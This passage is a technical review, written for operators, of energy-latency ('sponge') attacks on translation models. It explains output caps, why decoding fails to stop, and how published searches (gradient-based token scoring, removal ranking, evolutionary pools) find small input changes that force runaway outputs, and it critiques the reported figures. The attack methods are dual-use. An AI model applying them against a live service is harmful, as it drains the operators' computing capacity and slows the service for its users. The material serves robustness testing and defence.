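The same model can therefore have very different headroom in different software. Helsinki-NLP trains its opus-mt models with Marian, which allows a 20-token sentence to grow threefold, while the version for Transformers allows it to grow more than 25-fold. For longer sentences, however, Marian's default limit exceeds fairseq's (from 67 source tokens), CTranslate2's (from 86) and the 512-token limit of opus-mt-de-en (from 171).

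For a source-relative cap of $\alpha$ times the source length plus a constant $\beta$, the formula becomes

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{\alpha\, m' + \beta}{n}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of tokens in the changed source, because the toolkit calculates the cap from the text it receives. An attacker can therefore raise the cap slightly. A misspelling that splits one token into four, as in the "langauge" example, adds three source tokens, which raises Marian's cap by nine. For the 20-token sentence, this increases the headroom from 3 to 3.45.

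If the change adds no tokens and $\beta$ is zero, the headroom is $\alpha$ divided by the normal ratio of output to source length. With Marian's factor of three and the median ratios from MultiUN, the headroom is 2.7 for French-English and 1.3 for Chinese-Russian. At the 90% quantile for Chinese-Russian, the ratio is 5, so the cap would cut the translation short. If these ratios hold for tokens, one multiple does not suit all language pairs. Adding a constant helps with very short sources, whose translations can be several times as long. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, a two-token source may produce up to 14 tokens, and a 20-token source up to 50.

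Batching can also raise a source-relative cap. In *different translations w/ different batch parameters?*, Steve (2022) asked on Marian's discussion forum why changing only the batch settings changed the translations. The developer Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt replied that the longest sentence in a batch sets the maximum output length for all of them. If a 20-token sentence shares a batch with a 100-token one, its cap is 300 tokens instead of 60 and its headroom is 15 instead of 3. Marian's server translates one sentence at a time by default, so this affects only operators who turn batching on. Grouping sentences of similar length reduces the effect.

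Junczys-Dowmunt added that he had never seen this problem in normal translation, and that outputs so much longer than their source usually indicate a broken model. The model was only partly trained. It often repeated itself, and its repetitive outputs tended to get longer as the limits went up. This suggests that a factor of three rarely limits a working model, yet a tenth of Chinese-Russian translations are five or more times as long as their source. Different units of length or badly matched sentence pairs in MultiUN could explain the discrepancy.

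### Measuring headroom on real traffic

Published output lengths and default settings can be used for a first estimate of how much longer an output could become. For a system already in use, an operator can measure this from a few days of ordinary requests.

1. Find the cap that really applies. Read the settings of the running service, not just the model's configuration file, then block the end token for a few test sentences and count the steps until decoding stops. Use sources of several lengths, since a cap that rises with them is source-relative. If the service uses batches, repeat the test with a short sentence next to a long one.

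2. For each request, record the language pair, the number of source tokens, the number of output tokens, the cap and whether decoding ended at the end token or at the cap. Count with the model's own vocabulary, because word or character counts will give a different ratio. If the service splits documents into sentences, record each sentence separately, as each has its own cap.

3. Set aside the outputs that reached the cap and look at them individually. Some will be long texts that the cap cut short, and others will be translations that failed to stop. Neither kind shows a normal output length, and a large number of them is a problem in itself.

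4. Sort the remaining requests by language pair and then by source length, for example into groups of 1–10, 11–20, 21–40, 41–80 and more than 80 tokens. Rare language pairs may need a longer period of recording before each group has enough requests.

5. Calculate the headroom for each request and take the median and the 90% quantile in each group. Dividing the cap by the average output length hides the most exposed requests. With a cap of 512, outputs of 10 and 90 tokens have headroom of 51.2 and 5.7, but their average length of 50 tokens would suggest 10.2 for both.

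6. Note the cap in tokens next to each result. Under a fixed cap of 512, a request with a normal output of 4 tokens has far more headroom than one with 97, but either can take up to 512 decoder steps. The headroom shows how misleading the size of a request can be, and the cap determines the most that a single request can cost.

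## Testing for inputs that delay the end of a translation

Headroom limits how far an output can grow. To find out whether a small change to the source can make a particular model use that headroom, an operator has to search for such changes. Published searches use different methods, but most work by keeping the end token from becoming the most probable next token. Models sometimes delay the end token without any attacker, and the reasons explain where a search is likely to succeed.

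### Why a translation runs on

A runaway translation often starts as a hallucination, an output that has lost its connection to the source. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained a small German-English model and then added one common word to the start of sentences from its training data, trying 30 different words on each. They counted a sentence as memorised if models trained without it translated it much worse. Of the 100 most strongly memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of the words, compared with one of 100 other sentences chosen at random. With a cruder measure of memorisation, the counts were eight memorised sentences and four random ones.

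Raunak and colleagues distinguish detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat phrases. A detached hallucination can end after a few words, so hallucinations are not always long. In their example of an oscillatory one, a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas became a rambling 28-word statement about the US. The correct translation has seven words.

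*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) estimates how much the source and the earlier output each contribute to the next token. When the researchers altered the beginning of the output and the model hallucinated, it largely ignored the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) lists competing explanations for hallucination: the decoder may rely too little on the source, on too small a part of it, or on the same part at every step. The last explanation would fit a loop particularly well, because a decoder that keeps using the same source tokens gets no signal that it has already translated them.

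Once the source has little influence, the decoder depends mainly on its own earlier output, and repetition there encourages more repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gave language models several copies of a sentence and found that almost every extra copy raised the probability of the same sentence coming next. Even one repeated token had an effect. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the effect is stronger for sentences that already had a high probability, which greedy decoding tends to produce. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that the probabilities of repeated tokens soon level off at a point where the next repetition is almost certain. That leaves very little probability for the end token.

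Those experiments used language models, which have no separate source text to guide them out of repetition. But Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a translation model in 2019. Many of its longest outputs ended with one or a few words repeated many times. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes newer language models, with up to 31 billion parameters, that still repeat a short phrase until they reach the output cap.

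A decoder that drew each token at random from the whole vocabulary would eventually stop, because the end token always keeps some probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) for networks whose internal values stay within fixed bounds, as they do in most practical designs. They also proved that common decoding methods lack this guarantee. Greedy decoding, beam search and the usual forms of sampling consider only the highest-ranked tokens at each step, so they never stop if the end token never ranks high enough.

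Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.01 at every step and some other token always has a higher probability. Sampling from the whole vocabulary would reach a cap of 512 tokens in about 0.6% of cases, whereas greedy decoding would reach it every time. The proof by Welleck and colleagues uses a specially constructed network, so it does not show how often this happens. However, their experiments with trained language models produced outputs far longer than any text in the training data.

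### How far beam search helps

Beam search can fail to prevent runaway outputs, even though it favours short translations when it scores them by raw probability. In a loop, each extra token has a probability so close to one that it hardly lowers the score.

Suppose that after 20 tokens the end token has a probability of 0.1 and a rival token has 0.5. If every later token has a probability of 0.8, the longer candidate falls behind the finished one after eight more tokens, and beam search returns the short translation. If the rival token instead starts a loop in which every token has a probability of 0.999, the longer candidate reaches the 512-token cap with a relative score of 0.31 and beats the finished one, which has 0.1.

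The usual length correction can make this worse, because hundreds of near-certain tokens raise the average log probability per token. If the first 20 tokens each had a probability of 0.8, the finished candidate would average −0.32 per token and the looping one −0.01, which is better because it is closer to zero.

When the end token is the second most likely next token, beam search keeps the finished translation as a candidate, whereas greedy decoding discards it. This may be why Feng and colleagues found that their inputs lengthened outputs slightly more under greedy decoding than under beam search with two to five candidates. With random sampling, the effect was strongest at the lowest temperature they tried, which is the setting closest to greedy decoding. A test should therefore use the same decoding settings as the real service.

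### Length has no gradient

Researchers usually search for troublesome inputs with a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how a result responds to a slight change in each input value. This does not work for output length. Length is a count, and a slight change in the input usually leaves it the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. For example, if the end token scores 0.8 points above the next-best token at step 20, a change that cuts the gap to 0.1 brings the model much closer to continuing, but the length is still 20. Once the gap falls below zero, the length may jump to 21 or to 512.

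Wang and colleagues replaced the length with a quantity that changes smoothly. Before the model turns its results into probabilities, each token has a raw score. Let $s_t(\text{EOS})$ be the end token's score at step $t$ and $s_t(z)$ the score of another token $z$. For an output of $k$ steps, the search minimises

$$\tilde{J}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \max\Bigl\{\, s_t(\text{EOS}) - \max_{z \neq \text{EOS}} s_t(z),\; -\varepsilon \Bigr\}$$

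The difference inside the braces is the end token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. Under greedy decoding, the output ends at the first step where this difference is positive. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets a floor on the difference, so the search gains nothing by further lowering the end token's score at a step where it is already well below the highest.

Here is an output of three steps, two words and then the end token, with invented scores and $\varepsilon = 1$:

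| Step | End token | Best rival | Lead | Lead with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 5.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sum is −1.2. Steps 1 and 2 are at the floor and have no gradient, so the search works only on step 3. Without the floor, the search could take 2 off the sum by changing the lead at step 1 from −7 to −9, which would not change the translation's length.

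Now suppose that a change to the source gives the end token a score of 3.1 and its rival 3.4 at step 3. The lead becomes −0.3 and the sum falls to −2.3. The model writes the rival token and goes on to step 4. If the end token leads there by 0.4, the output has four steps, and the search adds the new step to the sum and tries another change. The search may not need to repeat this all the way to the cap. Once the output starts to repeat itself, each repetition makes the next one more likely, and the model keeps writing other tokens instead of the end token without further changes to the source.

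A second difficulty is that a source token can be replaced by another token but not changed slightly. Wang and colleagues represented each chosen position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusted the weights over 800 rounds. They then sampled one token for each position according to the weights. The sampled tokens may not produce a long output even if the mixture did.

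### A score for each source token

Chen and colleagues use the gradient to decide which source token to change. Their score for an output of $n$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$ is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl[\, p_t(\text{EOS}) + p_t(o_t) \,\bigr]$$

where $p_t(\text{EOS})$ is the probability of the end token at step $t$ and $p_t(o_t)$ is the probability of the token the model chose. The aim is to make $f$ small. The model represents each source token as a vector, so they differentiate $f$ with respect to every number in that vector and add up the results. The total is the token's importance.

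The first term makes the end token less probable, which should delay it. Feng and colleagues say the second makes the model less sure of its original translation, so that it departs from a sentence that was heading towards a natural end. To test the second term, they removed it and repeated the search on nine models with three kinds of change to the input. The resulting inputs were less effective in 20 of the 27 comparisons, and output lengths rose about 18% less on average. On one English-German model, however, single changes of all three kinds worked slightly better without the term.

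Wang's objective follows the stopping condition more closely. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.50 at the last step and its rival has 0.40. A change to the source then lowers these to 0.35 and 0.20. Chen's score improves because the end token's probability has dropped. Wang's objective worsens because the end token's lead in raw score has grown from 0.22 to 0.56, and the output still ends at the same step.

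Adding up the derivatives can also hide an important token. If a token's vector has one derivative of +5 and another of −5, they cancel and the token appears not to matter. Such errors make the search less efficient but don't produce false findings, because Chen and colleagues use the score only to decide where to make changes. They then run the model on the changed sentences and measure the output lengths.

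### The test loop

Chen and colleagues' procedure starts from a normal sentence. It ranks the sentence's tokens by importance, tries different small changes to the most important one, translates each resulting sentence and keeps the one with the longest output. They allowed up to three rounds, each starting from the sentence kept in the previous one, so the final text differs from the original in at most three places.

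| Kind of change | How the search makes it | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Character | inserts a letter or digit at every possible position in the word | a typing error |
| Token | replaces the token with another from the vocabulary, chosen with the gradient | often an obviously misplaced word |
| Sentence structure | replaces a word with one suggested by the language model BERT and keeps the grammatical structure | a normal sentence, possibly with another meaning |

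The character search is thorough but needs many translations. An eight-letter word has nine positions for an extra character, and trying 26 letters in upper and lower case plus ten digits at each position makes 558 sentences to translate. For token changes, the gradient predicts the effect of every replacement, so the model does not have to translate a sentence for each one. But the prediction assumes small changes, and swapping one word for another changes the model's vector representation a lot.

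For structure changes, the search first parses the sentence into a tree of phrases. In an example from Feng and colleagues, "our group" becomes "our team", which leaves the tree unchanged. The new sentence has no spelling mistake for a filter to find. Character changes matter more to an operator worried about accidental delays, since customers often mistype words but seldom replace one with an unrelated word.

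Feng and colleagues report that searching for a single change takes 16 to 19 seconds per sentence on average, depending on the kind of change. At 17 seconds each, 1,000 sentences would take just under five hours. Search time rises roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Searching without gradients

A tester who cannot see the model's parameters can still rank the source tokens by removing them one at a time. Feng and colleagues translate the sentence once in full and once without each token, and compare the output lengths. If the full sentence gives 20 output tokens, and removing one source token gives 34 while removing another gives 8, they pick the first, because a change of 14 is larger than a change of 12. The ranking ignores whether the output gets longer or shorter, so a token can rank highly just because the sentence has less to translate without it. The ranking needs $m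 + 1$ translations for a source of $m$ tokens. The search then tries the same three kinds of change as before, except that it picks replacement tokens at random.

They call this causal inference because they change the source and measure the effect on the translation's length. It is a limited form of causal inference, because removing one word at a time misses effects that depend on two words together. Even so, for character changes this search beat the gradient-based one by about 32%, so testers who have the model's parameters should consider running both.

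*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary search that needs no original sentence. The search starts with a pool of random texts of a fixed length and measures the time or energy each one takes. The 10% that take the most become parents of the next generation. The search joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some of the words at random, and measures again. A second version, for testers with access to the model, replaces the measurement with an estimate of the number of operations.

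The evolutionary search looks for the text of a given size that takes the most computation to translate, however strange that text may be, whereas Chen and colleagues look for the small change to a normal sentence that adds the most computation. Results from the evolutionary search therefore give little information about typing errors. The search also needs many requests. Shumailov and colleagues used it against Microsoft's translation service, where it raised response times to several seconds. They ran it four times, each time with a pool of 500 texts for 50 generations, which makes about 100,000 measurements. They put the total at around 200,000 queries, including tests.

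Response time is also a noisy measure. It includes network delay, and a service may return stored answers almost immediately. Shumailov and colleagues suspect the service they tested did this, because their best texts kept losing their effect and the pool had to adapt. In tests on their own hardware, energy was a steadier measure than time. Where the response includes the translation, its length is a better measure than either, because neither the network nor the load on the server affects it.

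Operators should run such searches on a separate copy of the model, since a successful search takes capacity away from customers. Shumailov and colleagues had no copy of Microsoft's system, so they ran their tests at night, sent one text at a time, and reported the problem to the company.

### More source tokens or a missing end token

Changing the source text can make a request take more computation, either because the text splits into more tokens or because the output fails to end. In an example by Shumailov and colleagues, one wrong letter splits a rare word into seven tokens instead of four. The number of characters stays the same, so a character limit would not catch the change.

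At the speeds in the earlier worked example, three extra source tokens take about 2 milliseconds to read, less than a quarter of the time one decoder step takes. The table applies those speeds to four invented results for the same sentence.

| Result | Source tokens | Output tokens | Stopped by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 20 | 20 | end token | 215 ms |
| A word splits further | 23 | 22 | end token | 237 ms |
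| The output fails to end | 20 | 512 | output cap | 5,135 ms |
| Both | 23 | 512 | output cap | 5,137 ms |

In the second row, the output also grows by two tokens, which might happen if the model copies an unfamiliar name piece by piece. In the last row, the split may also be why the output fails to end.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa, a model that classifies text and writes no translation, so a missing end token cannot explain the results. On two tasks with inputs of 50 characters, the attack texts took about twice the energy of normal ones and roughly 30% more time. On a third task they took almost 27 times the energy, so an operator should measure the time and energy used to read the input rather than assume they are small. The search favors any increase in time or energy, so for translation it combines the effects of reading the input and writing the output. Only separate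 counts of source and output tokens can show how much each contributed.

### What to record

For every changed sentence, a tester should keep enough information to repeat the result and find its cause:

- both source texts, with the kind and number of changes
- the number of source tokens before and after the change
- the number of output tokens before and after, and the lengthening factor
- the output cap, and whether the end token or the cap stopped the output
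- the output itself
- the model and software versions, the number of candidates in the beam, and any length correction or sampling
- the time and energy, averaged over several runs, with the hardware and batch size
- the number of sentences the search translated, including those that did not produce a long output

The output text needs to be checked because a longer translation can be correct. For example, replacing a word may turn an abbreviation into something that has to be spelled out in the target language. A translation that repeats a phrase until it reaches the length cap is an error. Rerunning the worst cases with a higher cap shows whether their translations would have ended on their own.

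A tester needs to convert published results before comparing them with these records. Chen and colleagues report the percentage increase in decoder steps, so 100% means a lengthening factor of 2, and 900% a factor of 10. They also average the step counts across sentences before calculating the increase. Suppose two sentences normally give 10 and 90 tokens, and give 510 and 90 after the changes. The average rises from 50 to 300, a factor of 6, but the individual factors are 51 and 1, which average 26. A reader can't tell from either 6 or 26 that one of the translations got no longer, so a tester should also report the median and the share of outputs that reached the cap.

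### How a failed search can mislead

A search that finds no long outputs may have been too small. When Wang and colleagues replaced 30% of the source tokens at random, 79 of a million translations were longer than 100 tokens. If such cases were spread evenly, a test of 10,000 random changes would miss them all about 45% of the time. A larger random test that found no long outputs would put an upper bound on how often they occur by accident, but not on what a deliberate search could find.

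The search can also fail even when the model is vulnerable. When the gradient-based search by Wang and colleagues had to use real source tokens and could change only some of them, its success rate was fairly low. When it could change the tokens' vectors freely, including to values that match no token, the model produced outputs of more than 500 tokens every time. The model could therefore produce very long outputs, but it was hard to find real tokens that triggered them. The perfect success rate overstates the danger, because nobody can type those vectors into a translation service. The low rate may understate it, because a better search over real tokens might succeed more often.

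Raunak and colleagues found far more hallucinations among memorised training sentences than among others. Testers normally avoid training data because they want to measure how a model handles new text, but in these tests they should include some if they have access to it. If they don't, standard phrases that appear in many documents, such as legal notices, would be sensible candidates.

If the service samples randomly, translating each sentence once isn't enough. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a language model repeated itself in none of three attempts at a long task but in two of ten. If the true rate were 20%, three attempts would show no repetition about half the time, and ten would show none about 11% of the time. The paper recommends making at least ten attempts and reporting how many triggered repetition.

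Even a long search with several methods and well-chosen sentences can miss a problem. To rule one out, an operator would need a formal proof that no permitted change to the input leads to a long output. Wang and colleagues attempted such a proof only for a very small image-captioning model.

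## Reading the published tests on translation models

The results of a successful search need to be read as carefully as those of a failed one, because the reported increase depends on how long the outputs were originally, which cap applied and how the researchers averaged their results. The main laboratory tests appeared between 2019 and 2024, and in all of them the researchers ran the models themselves. The models are small by current standards. The six in the 2024 test take up between 235 MB and 1.08 GB. An operator cannot use these results to predict how a dedicated translation model released in 2025 or 2026 would respond.

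### Random and optimised changes to a recurrent model

Wang and colleagues tested a German-English model with recurrent layers, the standard design before the Transformer. It scored 27.6 BLEU and was trained with outputs limited to 50 tokens. They picked 100 sentences whose translations had at most 75 tokens and made 10,000 random variants of each. They did this three times, replacing 30%, then 50%, then all of the source tokens.

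Of the million translations at each setting, 79 were longer than 100 tokens at the mildest setting (about one in 12,700), and 11 and 3 were at the other two. A few unusually vulnerable sentences could account for most of the 79. Wang and colleagues explain the order of the three counts by noting that fewer variants are possible when fewer tokens change. That explanation is incomplete, because the success rate of a random search depends on the share of variants that produce long translations, not on how many variants exist. Perhaps a partly intact sentence is more likely to produce a long translation than a string of unrelated words.

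The longest output had 312 tokens and came from a six-token source, a ratio of 52, which matches the paper's headline claim of outputs 50 times as long as the input. This ratio compares the output with the source rather than with the normal translation, but a six-token sentence normally has a short translation, so the lengthening factor was probably similar. This output was the most extreme result among three million translations.

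The gradient-based search found long outputs more often, but it destroyed the source sentence. In one example, a German sentence about handing a weapon over a fence kept only "Die", "und" and the full stop. The rest became fragments such as "namen", "descri" and "utt", and the model's output repeated "names" over and over. Nobody would mistake that source for a typing error. The outputs of more than 500 tokens required vectors that no one can type.

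The same method almost completely failed on a public image-captioning model, which also writes one word at a time until it predicts an end token. Out of 500 images, Wang and colleagues found one that produced a caption longer than 20 words, and that caption had 25. They attribute this to the model's strong bias towards captions of the length found in its training data. Autoregressive decoding therefore makes runaway output possible, but some models are very hard to attack this way.

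### Texts of fifteen characters

Shumailov and colleagues tested Transformers, both finding the inputs and measuring energy and time. With access to each model, they ran their evolutionary search for 1,000 generations with a pool of 1,000 texts, each 15 characters long. The table compares the results with ordinary text of the same length. The years refer to the models' translation competitions.

| Model | GPU energy, random characters | GPU energy, evolved text | GPU time, evolved text | Time per text, ordinary and evolved |
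|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French, 2014 | × 2.7 | × 4.3 | × 3.9 | 0.10 s, 0.37 s |
| English-German, 2016 | × 1.6 | × 27.8 | × 24.2 | 0.09 s, 2.09 s |
| English-German, 2018 | × 1.4 | × 30.8 | × 26.5 | 0.27 s, 7.25 s |
| English-Russian, 2019 | × 2.8 | × 26.4 | × 22.9 | 0.31 s, 7.19 s |

The original table labels these times as milliseconds, but they must be seconds. The 2016 model used 8.6 joules on an ordinary text. Using that much energy in 0.09 milliseconds would take about 95 kilowatts, but the GPU had a limit of 250 watts.

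Three of the four models show nearly the same increase, which suggests that their outputs hit a common limit. Shumailov and colleagues used models from fairseq. If its default cap of 200 tokens applied, time factors of 23 to 26 would mean that ordinary texts produced about eight or nine tokens, which is plausible for 15 characters. The English-French model seems to have produced longer outputs without reaching the cap. For that model, random characters already accounted for more than half of the added energy.

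Shumailov and colleagues also took the texts they had evolved on the 2016 English-German model and sent them to the other three models without any further search. GPU energy rose by factors of 2.8, 1.8 and 2.7. Across all the hardware they tried, energy and time rose by factors between 1.6 and 3.3. Random characters raised GPU energy on the same three models by factors of 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8, so an attacker who guessed wrong about the model would have done about as well with random characters. *Energy-Latency Attacks* likewise describes white-box attacks as designed for predefined environments or very specific models. Preparing an attack on one's own copy of a model therefore remains a threat mainly to services that run the same model.

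On the model the texts were evolved for, the evolved texts used 40.9 times as much GPU energy as ordinary texts in the second set of runs, compared with 27.8 times in the first. Most of the gap comes from the ordinary texts, which used 6.4 joules in the second set and 8.6 in the first. The evolved texts used 260 and 239 joules, respectively. Shumailov and colleagues also warn that energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations, so 28 and 41 are best treated as the same finding.

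Text that splits into many tokens can also be easy to recognise. Shumailov and colleagues give the example "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which takes one token per character. A service could reject such strings without losing many customers.

### One change to an ordinary sentence

The test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to what a careless or malicious user of a translation service might do. They took 1,000 sentences for each of three public systems and changed one to three places in each sentence. The systems were a Helsinki-NLP model with a cap of 512 tokens, a model from the research institute AllenAI with a cap of 200, and Google's T5, also listed with a cap of 200. The table gives their results for a single change as factors.

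| System and kind of change | Decoder steps | CPU latency | CPU energy | GPU latency | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, character | 6.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Helsinki, token | 28.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Helsinki, structure | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| T5, character | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| T5, token | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| T5, structure | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
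| AllenAI, character | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AllenAI, token | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AllenAI, structure | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The abstract reports latency increases of 85% to 3,153%. The highest figure comes from replacing a token in the input to the Helsinki model on a CPU. Some results fall below the range, since inserting a character slowed the AllenAI model by only 27% on a CPU and 22% on a GPU. The three character rows matter most to an operator worried about customers' typos, and they range from a barely noticeable delay to a ninefold one. Even these results are for the worst character a search could find, not a typical typo.

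Replacing more tokens had the most effect where the output could still get longer. With three tokens replaced, the Helsinki model took 40 times as many steps as normal. T5 went from 4.1 to 4.3 times as many with the second replacement, and the third added nothing.

### Steps, time and energy

In the Helsinki results, replacing one token multiplied the number of steps by 28.0 and CPU latency by 32.5, so the average step took about 16% longer in the long translations. This slight slowdown fits the growing term in the cost formula and suggests that the models used a key-value cache.

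On the GPU, latency grew by a factor of only 20.5. The fixed time spent running the encoder and preparing the GPU could explain why the factor is below 28, though this is only a guess. If that time made up 28% of a normal request, multiplying the rest by 28 would give $0.28 + 0.72 \times 28 = 20.4$, close to the measured factor.

GPU energy grew by a factor of 16.3, less than latency did, so the GPU drew about a fifth less power on average during the long translations. Shumailov and colleagues used the same type of GPU, a GeForce 1080 Ti, but found that energy grew faster than time. An operator therefore cannot convert between time and energy with a fixed correction.

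For small increases, the measurements are too noisy for such comparisons. Replacing a token raised the AllenAI model's steps by 25% and its CPU latency by 49%, while inserting a character raised the steps by 35% but the latency by only 27%.

### The four methods used for comparison

Chen and colleagues ran four mistranslation tests for comparison. SynError adds artificial typing errors, and Seq2Sick replaces words until the output is entirely different. SIT and TransRepair translate similar sentences and look for inconsistencies between the translations. With one change, these methods raised the Helsinki model's average steps by between 0.2% and 19%. On the other two systems, the results ranged from 8% fewer steps to 7% more.

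The comparison favours the new method because it selects for long outputs, while the others select for translation errors. To show that the gradient explains the difference, Chen and colleagues would have had to allow the same number of attempts with random changes.

Averages also obscure some long outputs that the older methods found. Feng and colleagues later published the largest increase for each method. On the Helsinki model, a single change by Seq2Sick made one sentence take about 20 times as many steps, and the largest factors for SIT and SynError were about 15 and 11. Anyone who already runs such tests should log the output lengths, since the results may include a runaway translation that nobody noticed.

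### What counts as a success

Chen and colleagues also report how often the search succeeded. They count a changed sentence $x'$ as a success if

$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \ge \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of decoder steps, MSE is the mean squared error of the step counts for unchanged sentences of the same source length, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the test is. At $\lambda = 3$, their method succeeded for 68.9% of sentences on average. At $\lambda = 5$, every older method stayed below 5% on the Helsinki model.

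The units in the definition don't match, because the left side is in steps and the mean squared error (MSE) is in steps squared. Chen and colleagues justify the choice of 3 by saying that 99.73% of inputs should lie within three MSE, but that rule holds for standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the lengths of normal outputs have a standard deviation of 4 steps, three standard deviations are 12 extra steps and three times the MSE is 48. For a normal output of 20 tokens, an attack would therefore have to lengthen the output by a factor of 1.6 if the threshold is three standard deviations, or 3.4 if it is three times the MSE.

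Under either reading, an attack can count as a success even when the output is far from runaway. At $\lambda = 5$, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 98% for character changes to the Helsinki model's input and 76% for token changes, even though token changes added almost five times as many steps on average. They may have swapped the character and token labels, or an extra character may have lengthened nearly every translation somewhat, while a replaced token lengthened fewer of them by much more. At $\lambda = 0$, even an output of unchanged length counts as a success, so the high rates of some older methods at that setting are little evidence that those methods lengthen translations.

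### Which models were they?

According to the paper's text, the Helsinki model translates from English to Chinese and T5 from English to German, but the paper's table has them the other way round. The reference for the Helsinki model leads to an English-German model, but its listed vocabulary of 65,001 tokens is the same size as that of an English-Chinese model in the later study by Feng and colleagues, so its language pair remains unclear. T5's cap is also uncertain, since one table lists 300 tokens and another 200.

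These errors make it hard to repeat the test exactly or to judge whether the normal outputs were the usual length for their language, but they do not invalidate the finding that small changes produced long outputs.

### How much of the difference comes from the cap

Feng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2022 study, extended the test to nine models, six of which translate. The new translation models were a MarianMT model for English to Chinese, a model from the University of Campinas for English to Portuguese, and Facebook's FairSeq model for English to German. The next table gives the average lengthening factor after one change. In each pair, the first number comes from the search with access to the parameters and the second from the search without it.

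| Model | Listed cap | Character | Token | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 512 | 6.6 / 10.1 | 28.0 / 26.6 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| MarianMT | 512 | 1.5 / 1.7 | 3.3 / 3.2 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Campinas | 200 | 3.6 / 5.9 | 7.0 / 6.0 | 5.1 / 5.7 |
| T5 | 200 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 4.2 | 1.8 / 3.5 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 1.7 |
| FairSeq | 200 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

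A simple model helps to separate the effect of the cap from the rest. Suppose that a share $p$ of the changed sentences runs all the way to the cap $C$, that the others keep their normal length, and that both groups have the same average normal length $\mu$. The average lengthening factor is then

$$1 + p\left(\frac{C}{\mu} - 1\right)$$

$C/\mu$ is the headroom of a sentence of average length. For the Helsinki model, the factor of 40.2 after three token changes implies that $\mu$ was at most $512/40.2 = 12.7$ tokens, because no output can be longer than the 512-token cap. If $\mu$ was 12.7, the factor of 28.0 after a single change means that about 69% of the outputs reached the cap.

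If the same 69% had run to a cap of 200 tokens, the average factor would have been about 11. The lower cap would have removed more than half of the increase, and the Helsinki model would have done less than three times as badly as T5 instead of seven times. The caps therefore account for much, but by no means all, of the difference between the systems in the 2022 study.

The MarianMT model has the same 512-token cap as the Helsinki model, but replacing one token made its outputs only 3.3 times as long. If its normal outputs averaged between 13 and 20 tokens, only 6 to 9% of the attacked outputs ran to the cap. Among the models with a cap of 200, the Campinas model's outputs became 7.0 times as long and FairSeq's 1.3 times. An operator can calculate the headroom from the configuration, but has to test the model to find $p$.

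The largest increases confirm that some outputs reached the cap. For one sentence, replacing a single token multiplied the Helsinki model's steps by exactly 128, which is the cap of 512 divided by a normal output of four. The Campinas model's maximum is 50, or its cap of 200 divided by four. FairSeq's maximum for the search with access to the parameters is 11.1, or 200 divided by 18, so even a model with a small average increase can have a bad worst case.

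T5 does not fit this pattern. Its largest factors are 19.17, 10.45 and 8.85, and multiplying them by 6, 11 and 13 gives 115 each time. Its outputs probably stopped at 115 tokens, or a multiple of that, rather than at the 200 or 300 in the tables. A limit elsewhere in the software could be the reason.

### Results without access to the parameters

For the three original systems, the results with access to the parameters match those from 2022 to the last decimal place. Even the GPU timings are identical, although Feng and colleagues list A4500 GPUs and the earlier study used 1080 Ti cards. These rows are evidently copies, so they don't count as a second measurement. The results for the search without access to the parameters and for the three additional translation models are new evidence, but they come from a team that overlaps with the first.

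Hiding the parameters hardly protected the models. In 11 of the 18 comparisons in the table, the search without access to the parameters produced the larger increase. On the Helsinki model, inserting one character lengthened outputs tenfold on average when the search lacked the parameters and 6.6-fold when it had them. This suggests that the gradient is a rather weak guide to which token to change, and that most of the increase comes from trying many changes and keeping the longest output.

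The search needed several hundred translations to place a single character. Feng and colleagues ran the models themselves, so nothing limited their requests, but a real service might slow down or block a user who sent that many versions of one sentence.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more changes lead to larger increases, but their results contain exceptions. In the tests without access to the parameters, T5's average factor for token changes fell from 4.2 with one change to 3.9 with two and 3.6 with three. A search that could always keep its best earlier sentence would never get worse with more changes. This search presumably had to make another change in each later round even when it shortened the output, so these figures understate what a better search would find.

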